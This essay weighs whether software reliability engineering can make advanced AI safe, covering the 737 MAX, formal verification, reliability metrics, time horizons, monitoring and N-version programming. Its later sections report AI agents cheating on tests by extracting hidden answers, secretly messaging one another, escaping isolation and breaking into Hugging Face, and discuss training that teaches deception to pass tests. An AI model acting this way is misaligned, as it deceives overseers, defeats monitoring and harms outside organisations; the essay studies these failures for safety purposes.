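According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though engineers verify flight software mainly by reviewing, analysing and testing the code, methods the two describe as elementary, slow and expensive. They trace all failures of modern aircraft to requirements validation, sometimes along with mistakes in the earlier steps or in the organisations responsible.

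Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was supposed to act when the nose was too high, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading. The engineers had not accounted for how likely or how dangerous such a fault was. For illustration, suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flying hours and the fleet flies a million hours a year. The function will then act on false readings about ten times a year. A calculation like this would have revealed the hazard, but a programmer who only checked the code against its specification had no reason to do it.

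Bloomfield and Rushby make a sweeping claim about accidents but name no other crash to support it. The distinction between the two kinds of failure also depends on what the written requirements include. If Boeing had required that no sensor fault endanger the aircraft, the same crashes would have counted as verification failures. But even if a few accidents belong in the other category, the pattern is evidence against relying mainly on removing faults to make AI safe.

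AI developers have trouble with both halves of the process. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody knows in detail how a trained model will act in a given case, which makes specification and verification difficult. The maker of a general-purpose model also doesn't know where customers will use it, which makes the first five steps difficult. American aviation regulators avoid the second problem by approving software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

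### What a proof covers

Formal verification is the strongest form of the seventh step. Engineers write the specification in mathematical language and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input. A computer checks each line of the proof. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years, but a short proof can cover every pair. Formal verification therefore avoids the limits on what passing tests can show.

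Engineers have specified the right behaviour of some important programs precisely enough to prove that the programs meet the specification. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its code meets its specification. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the language C, proved that the machine code it produces matches the behaviour of the original program. Both proofs rest on assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly, but if these hold, the proofs rule out whole classes of fault.

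However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something important. Suppose a bank's engineers prove that no transfer ever changes the total of all its customers' balances. A program could meet that requirement while sending every payment to the wrong customer, or sending no payments at all. The engineers can also require each transfer to take the right amount from the payer and add it to the named payee's balance. The program would still meet the specification if it paid a fraudster who had supplied the payee's details. Similarly, MCAS would still have pushed the nose down if Boeing had compiled it with CompCert, which is proved only to preserve the behaviour of the source code.

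### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to extend this approach to AI, and call the result "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the system will meet the specification, or that the chance of a breach is below some limit. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

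The proposal could suit an AI system that controls a power grid, because engineers understand the physics well and can state in numbers which voltages are safe. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant with internet access, because the world model would have to predict how people react to what they read.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they found elsewhere. When they presented their paper at a conference of the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2024, none of the company or government safety frameworks they had examined discussed hazards, requirements and separate protective components in this way. But they say the proposal covers only three of the eight steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out the system requirements, hazard analysis, validation of requirements,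 system specification and overall argument for safety. They allow that some of these may be implicit, but consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall argument the most important steps and the ones most likely to go wrong.

A simple bound shows why the omission matters. Let ε be the chance of a catastrophe that the verifier has proved for the world model, and let q be the chance that the model or the specification omits something important. Then:

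P(catastrophe) ≤ ε + q

If ε is one in a billion and q is 1%, the developer can claim only that the risk is below about 1%. A better proof that reduced ε to one in a trillion would make no practical difference. To reduce q, somebody has to search for missing hazards and check the specification against them, two of the steps the proposal leaves out. Nobody can write a good safety specification without doing this work, as the proposal's supporters could point out, but Boeing's engineers also had to write requirements, and they missed a fault in a single sensor.

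### Achiam and Byrnes on writing the specification

The written specification that Joshua Achiam asked for in 2022 would run to hundreds of pages and list, for each area of use, how an AI system should behave and how large an error is acceptable. For medical questions, it might list the symptoms for which the system must advise calling an ambulance, and how often the system may fail to do so.

Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that this works for a sensor but not for AGI. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a component of the Parker Solar Probe that had to work inside the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what a sensor should do: report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below fixed limits. They couldn't test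 the component in the sun's atmosphere, but they could test it for heat and radiation separately and check the measurements against a detailed theory of how it worked. The component worked the first time. This case is important for the argument from software because the engineers succeeded without the repair cycle, relying instead on a complete specification and a deep understanding of the device.

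Byrnes then imagines an AI system whose owner wants it to found and run a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos ran Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994, because it would have had to cover cloud computing, a business that he and his staff invented years later. If people could write down the right decision for every situation, they would hardly need the AI system. Byrnes suspects that a useful specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and he says he doesn't know how to write or test one.

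Several people replied to Byrnes that a specification need only say what must not happen. One pointed out that the law already does this for human founders. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies industrial accidents. She starts with the outcomes to avoid, then identifies the system states in which they could occur. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, engineers treat "outside in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, regardless of what the device is doing there.

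Byrnes had anticipated the point about law. If developers train an AI system to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, he argues, a clever system will find loopholes, however long the list. If they train it to obey the spirit, the list could be the single instruction not to do bad things, and a 300-page list would be no easier to enforce. He thinks nobody knows how to do either reliably.

The second half of this reply is overstated. A well-meaning system can still learn things from a long list, such as when a doctor would want it to withhold a dose, and people disagree about what counts as bad. Byrnes is right that the list doesn't make the system well-meaning. Human law has the same gap, and courts fill it by interpreting the rules after somebody has broken them, which helps little if the first breach is a catastrophe.

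Prohibitions work best when they concern something simple to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how operators keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by watching a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything that happens in the core. One of the replies to Byrnes proposes similar limits on the computing power and electricity that an AI system uses, along with a power cut-off switch that is separate from any network. Engineers could specify and test all of these. But while heat is a good guide to whether a reactor is safe, electricity use is a poor guide to what an AI system is doing, because an act such as forging an instruction to a bank takes hardly any electricity.

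### Models trained on written specifications

AI companies already write long specifications. A commenter who broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI pointed out that much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing down how they should respond to, for example, requests for medical advice or for help with a biological weapon, and that these documents grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which ranks sources of instructions so that a user can't override the company's prohibitions. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, mostly describes the character and judgement the company wants its models to have, along with a few absolute prohibitions. This is closer to the specification of motives that Byrnes had in mind than to Achiam's tables of tolerances.

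These documents weaken the claim that nobody can write a useful specification for a general-purpose system, but they don't show that models follow what is written. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method that the task prohibited as cheating. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often this happens. Even so, these tasks were short and explicit, and if a model breaks their rules, there is little reason to trust it to follow a much longer list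 of rules.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Developers can measure how well AI systems do on tasks with known answers even without a complete specification. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to apply the standards of critical engineering to such measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that took actions with tools instead of only answering questions.

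Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. It originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and found that accuracy was significantly higher on these than on the full set. Some of the failures in the full set had been mistakes by the people who specified the right behaviour, even for something as familiar as an airline refund.

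Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the tools fail at random. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same results, takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time.
- Robustness is whether it copes with the rewording, the new formats and the failing tools.
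- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of an agent's attempts at one task that succeed. Its score for that task is (2p − 1)^2, and its overall score is the average across all T tasks:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)^2

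An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)^2 = 0.36. With three successes it scores 0.04, and with five successes or none it scores 1. Two agents can have very different consistency even if each succeeds in 60% of all attempts at ten tasks. One that always succeeds at six tasks and always fails at the other four has a consistency of 1, while one that succeeds in three out of five attempts at every task has a consistency of 0.04. A manager could give the first agent the six tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

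With only five attempts, the measure gives erratic agents slightly too high a score. An agent with an even chance of success on each attempt should score zero, but it will average 0.2 because it will sometimes, by luck, succeed four or five times, or almost never.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a problem. Many models still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

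Other measures improved more. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed to be 80% confident, they were right closer to 80% of the time. They also broke far fewer of the airline's rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation. These improvements support the optimistic side because they suggest that developers can improve a form of reliability when they aim for it. However, Rabanser and colleagues tested only two sets of tasks, with a single set-up for each, and used another AI model to judge the violations.

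The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. The separate safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in one task out of 100 therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in four out of 100. The severity scale also stops at 1, which is reasonable for airline bookings but would give a leaked passport number and a catastrophe the same weight.

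### How long a task AI can complete

In its best-known measurements, METR fits a curve for each model that relates the model's chance of success to a task's difficulty, measured as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it gives an 80% chance. The horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how long the model takes, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

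The 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, but METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The 80% horizon was only about four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we treat both figures as exact, the curve between them has a simple form:

Odds of success = 16 hours / length of task

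A four-hour task has 4 to 1 odds of success, or 80%. A 99% chance requires odds of 99 to 1, which limits the task to about ten minutes, and a 99.9% chance limits it to about one minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for such short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. The ten-minute figure lies within that range, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

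A model can always succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. By Rabanser and colleagues' measure, it would score 1 on about two-thirds of those tasks.

Companies' own data show lower success on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google,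 after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible assignments.

Some of the difference from METR's results arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth as long. Naam argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap, and that messy tasks account for much of the rest. METR's evidence partly supports him, because success rates dropped substantially when its researchers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

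METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

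A plausible cause of this pattern is that developers train models by rewarding success, which a computer can check automatically in programming and mathematics. It can't do this for the choice of a research direction, because the right answer may take years to emerge. Advanced AI therefore meets the second condition for tasks with checkable answers, including many that banks and software companies care about. It doesn't yet meet that condition for the open-ended work that Byrnes describes, but companies have strong commercial reasons to use AI for that work anyway.

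### Consistent pursuit of the wrong aim

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Even a perfect score on all their reliability measures wouldn't rule this out, because the measures compare what an agent does with an answer key or a list of rules, and an agent can have more than one reason to produce the right answer.

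A model that aims to write programs that work and a model that aims to write programs that pass the tests can behave identically in testing. As long as the tests are good and the hidden answers are secure, more tests of this kind won't tell them apart. They behave differently once the second model finds a way to pass without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If the second model cheated successfully every time and nobody noticed, it would score 100% for accuracy and 1 for consistency.

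Testers can set traps, such as a task in which cheating looks easy and safe, and METR's results show that some models cheat even when no trap was set. But a trap gives evidence only about the wrong aims its designer thought of.

Greater reliability makes a wrong aim more dangerous. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that completes each step with 90% probability completes the plan about 12% of the time, and its failed attempts may alert someone. At 99.9% per step, it completes the plan 98% of the time.

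## Whether failures will be noticed and survived

A failure, such as a failed attempt at a harmful plan, helps engineers only if they notice it and can still act. Engineers usually notice failures in payment software and can fix them, but advanced AI might fail without anyone noticing, or its first serious failure might leave nobody able to repair it.

### Evident and hidden failures

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil explains how his old profession distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, but the essay gives only the engineer's own views.) A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver soon feels it, while a flat spare is a hidden one because the driver may not find out until another tyre bursts. In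 a refinery, operators quickly notice a large leak or a stopped pump, but they may not notice that a rarely used valve has stuck open. If a furnace then malfunctions and the valve can't cut off its fuel, what would have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire.

Hidden failures are often in emergency equipment, since people rarely use it. Engineers find them by testing. Suppose a valve sticks once in 20 years on average, and engineers test it every year and repair it at once if it has stuck. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so when an emergency comes:

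Chance that the valve is stuck ≈ (1/20 per year) × (1/2 year) = 2.5%

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.2%. If nobody tested the valve for ten years, the chance would reach about 39%.

This calculation works because a stuck valve fails in a test just as it would in an emergency. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may act differently as a result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents frequently reasoned about how to pass a test's automatic grader, and that some had read the research paper describing the test.

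The engineer's main worry is that training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers sometimes put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving its trainers. If it does deceive them, the failure is evident and they can learn from it. If the trainers then train the model until it passes, they reward it for passing, whether it has become honest or just better at deception.

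How much this matters depends on how often training teaches concealment. Imagine 100 models, of which 20 are deceptive, and a test that catches 18 of those. If developers discard the 18, they keep 82 models, of which two (2.4%) are deceptive. Suppose instead that they train the 18 until all pass, and 12 become honest while six learn to hide their deception. All 100 models now pass, and eight are deceptive. Training reduced the number of deceptive models from 20 to eight, but the test can't detect any of those eight. Developers can protect themselves by keeping some tests out of training, though this fails if what the six models learned also works on those tests. The numbers are invented, and the essay doesn't offer a measurement of the most important one, how many models learn to hide their deception.

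Training can also hide a failure when no model has failed a test. In one case OpenAI found, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, so anyone who looked only at the score would have seen a success. Axios reports that broadly similar attempts became more common during one training run, and that rewarding them may have reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI examined that run closely only after its agents had broken into another company.

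### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the success of the repair cycle as a reason to look for danger elsewhere. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues roughly as follows:

1. If developers can see a problem, try a remedy and try again, they will probably solve it.
2. AI is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe through a problem of that kind.
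3. So if AI does cause a catastrophe, the repair cycle will probably have failed on the problem responsible.
4. People who want to prevent a catastrophe should therefore concentrate on problems where the cycle would fail.

A sudden jump in capability would leave no time for a second attempt, and an AI system that deceived its overseers would prevent them from seeing that they needed one.

The argument is useful for deciding what to work on, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the repair cycle works for advanced AI and 50% if it doesn't. If there is a 10% chance that the cycle fails, the total risk is about 5.1%, and 98% of it comes from cases where the cycle fails. If there is only a 1% chance that the cycle fails, those cases still account for 83% of the risk, but the total is only 0.6%. People who disagree widely about how dangerous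 AI is could therefore all accept Wentworth's conclusion.

The first premise is also too generous to developers. Knight Capital's repair after its first, smaller loss was too narrow, and the Post Office dismissed years of complaints about Horizon. A catastrophe could come from a problem that developers could have seen and fixed but didn't, so focusing only on problems that defeat the repair cycle would miss part of the danger. Wentworth could answer that people who ignore a problem aren't running the cycle. That would save the premise, but "the cycle fails" would then cover ordinary negligence as well as deception and sudden jumps, and these need different remedies.

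### The case for expecting time to adapt

Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the twelve measures of reliability, and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to spread slowly enough for people to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from using those products. They argue that most benefits and risks come from use, which spreads much more slowly than the methods improve.

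Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that tests don't reveal. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

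Slow adoption also means that a system has to do minor jobs well before anyone trusts it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned. They see this filtering as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. They also think careless companies often do worse in the market. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo, which was known for caution, took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are too few to establish a rule, but in this industry the public could see who was responsible for a crash.

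Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI system might behave well in tests and harmfully later. They call this an engineering problem. Developers can use other AI systems to look for deception, and can examine a model's internal workings, which the model can't do to them. A harmful system that evades these checks still has to get past bank controls, network defences and other existing protections against human criminals.

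Kapoor and Narayanan call this last line of defence resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that resilience lets institutions respond to effects nobody could foresee. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they support this with the history of computer security. When the first internet worms (programs that copy themselves between machines) appeared, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Engineers responded by improving operating systems, browsers, automated testing and patch distribution, and companies paid people to report vulnerabilities. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. This is a better use of the software record than citing low fraud rates, because the defenders recovered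 from a new kind of attack.

The two concede that the same history won't automatically repeat, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI and governments have invested too little in protecting infrastructure such as schools, hospitals and power grids. They recommend measures that would help wherever an attack came from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

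Their forecast is also less reassuring about tail risk than it first appears, because it describes what they think is the median outcome and excludes military AI. Someone could accept that median and still think there was a one in ten chance of catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. But until research settles it, the possibility that the danger is real still adds to the overall risk. If there is a 90% chance that the danger doesn't exist, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall chance of catastrophe is 2%.

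*AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but disputes their predictions that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Persuasion matters because much of their confidence depends on people staying in control.

### Gradual release

AI companies use a similar argument to defend releasing their models. If a company releases a series of slightly better models, users find failures while each model is still too weak to do great harm. The company can fix those failures in the next model, and schools, banks and regulators get time to adjust. If the company kept its work secret until it had a far more powerful model, everyone would have to learn at once. OpenAI made this case in its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, which treated AGI as one point in a series of improving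 systems rather than a single leap.

The argument is good, but it leaves open how large a step is safe and when a company should stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of its cautious 2019 launch of the language model GPT-2. He also objected that the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that burden of proof, a company will release a model whose dangerous failures are hidden.

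Steven Byrnes thinks that gradual progress does not solve the hardest problem. However small the steps, there will be a first time that AI systems have an opportunity to seize power irreversibly, and they will have to behave well then, "with no do-overs". In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he compares this with the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the power, then one with two-tenths, and so on, would not make the full-sized bomb safe.

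Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took seriously the fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. MIRI's essay recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the scientists, decided he would leave if the chance of this was above three in a million. He and his colleagues understood the physics well enough to settle the question by calculation, without a trial. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a very capable system will do when it gets such an opportunity.

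Weaker AI systems misbehave in small ways that developers can learn from. Byrnes's comparison leaves out this advantage, since a small bomb doesn't ignite the atmosphere on a small scale. The advantage shrinks if a system behaves well only because it can't yet gain much by behaving badly. Its fault, like the refinery valve's, might then stay hidden until an emergency.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. They were trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unreleased research model did most of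 the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

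| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When somebody discovered it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another | 12 May | Late May, by one OpenAI team | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Week of 13 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents attacked its own internal networks again | 13 to 19 July | 19 July | By 26 August |
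| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents going online when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the board but decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff closed a route the agents had used to gain extra access and rebuilt the service. This happened to delete the message board, but the leaders who handled the incident didn't know how important the board was. By 8 July, the agents had rebuilt the board and were online again.

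The failure was therefore evident to some people at OpenAI about six weeks before the break-in, but those who could have stopped it didn't understand what it meant. This counts against Wentworth's first premise, since a detectable problem became serious because nobody put the signs together. The repair in early July had the same weakness as Knight's, since it dealt with the known fault but left the agents able to find another.

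The incident also contradicts part of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that risk comes mainly from using AI, so slow adoption gives people time. The main model involved had no customers, and the harm came from a test to find out what safeguards the company's models needed. Developers can't first show that a system is safe through harmless tests if the tests can harm outsiders.

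But the incident supported their case for resilience. Hugging Face, an ordinary company with no special knowledge of OpenAI's experiment, detected the intrusion within days, before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and found no sign of tampering with the public models or data on its site.

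OpenAI offers some evidence that better monitoring would have worked too. It had tools that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it wasn't running them on these tests. No monitor picked it up when some agents wrote that what the others were doing was unethical and refused to join in. The company says its current tools would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and a known failure is easier to detect than a new one. This kind of monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are really doing, and training them to write reasoning that passes the monitor could teach them to stop.

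Outside evidence about the missed warnings is limited. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff saw in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

None of this directly tests Byrnes's argument, which is about failures that the repair cycle can't handle. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and people could still shut them down, change the stolen passwords and rebuild the servers.

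### Repairs, pauses and delays

OpenAI's second repair was much broader than its first. It isolated the model responsible, separated risky experiments more strictly from the internet and from one another, and required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in training and tests where they use tools. It also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The new reward addresses one cause of the incident, but it is also the kind of training the MIRI essay warns about, so OpenAI will need tests that its models haven't trained on.

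The company also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and says the work caused significant costs and delays. This is evidence for the optimistic side, because a company in a competitive industry slowed down after a failure that had killed nobody. But its own staff had seen signs earlier, and it slowed down only after its agents had broken into another company.

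Whether such a response comes in time depends on a simple condition:

Time to notice + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice suspicious activity, and another day to connect it with Hugging Face. That was soon enough to deal with stolen passwords. But a failure that doubled in size every day would be 256 times larger after eight days. If it doubled every six hours, it would double 32 times and become about four billion times larger, so in practice it would run out of computers to affect long before anyone noticed. Some failures could do serious harm without growing. If the agents had copied and published instructions for making a pathogen instead of looking for test answers, discovering it an hour later might have been too late.

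OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is much shorter than eight days, but Knight Capital lost its $460 million in about 45 minutes. At a steady rate, it would have lost about $307 million in the first 30. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another gave it approval and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually wants severe incidents to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would remove most of the human delay but make the response depend on another piece of software.

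## Whether safeguards fail independently

OpenAI wants to add an automatic shutdown to its existing monitoring, network isolation and staff alerts. How much protection an extra safeguard adds depends on whether the fourth condition in the argument from software holds, namely that safeguards do not fail together.

Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous case in 100. If their misses are independent:

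Chance that all three miss = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a mistaken assumption that their designers shared. Then:

Chance that all three miss ≈ 0.001 + 0.009^3 ≈ one in 1,000

The combination is a thousand times worse than it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and the shared cause accounts for over 99.9% of the cases that get through. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference. To let only two cases in a million through, the designers would have to cut the fraction of each safeguard's misses that come from the shared cause from a tenth to one in 10,000.

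Engineers call it common-cause failure when safeguards fail together because of a shared weakness. CrowdStrike's tests and its rule checker had such a weakness, since neither checked whether the sensor supplied the value that the faulty rule needed.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method depends on the versions making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this, which used 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor in a simple anti-missile system.

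Students at two American universities wrote the versions and were told not to discuss them. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently at the average rate, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

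Voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate to 0.00004, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been at most 0.0000015, so the actual rate was at least 27 times what a designer who assumed independence would have expected.

One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everybody. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some versions also failed together because of different mistakes, in apparently unrelated parts of the code, that happened to affect the same inputs.

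Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, was the main critic of the experiment. He called the students' methods casual and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, with rules that isolate the teams and require their work to be diverse. In his own group's experiment, 82 faults were removed before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

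Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Avižienis's group had published no failure rates, and its earlier experiments had produced less reliable programs than Knight and Leveson's students had. The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics. The team used 20 versions written by a method close to the one Avižienis recommended, and also found that the versions didn't fail independently. In that experiment, voting among three versions cut the failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Better methods may well reduce joint failures, but the critics had no experiment showing that such methods eliminate them.

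Cost used to be the other obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than programs written by 27 students.

### Why tests can't confirm independence

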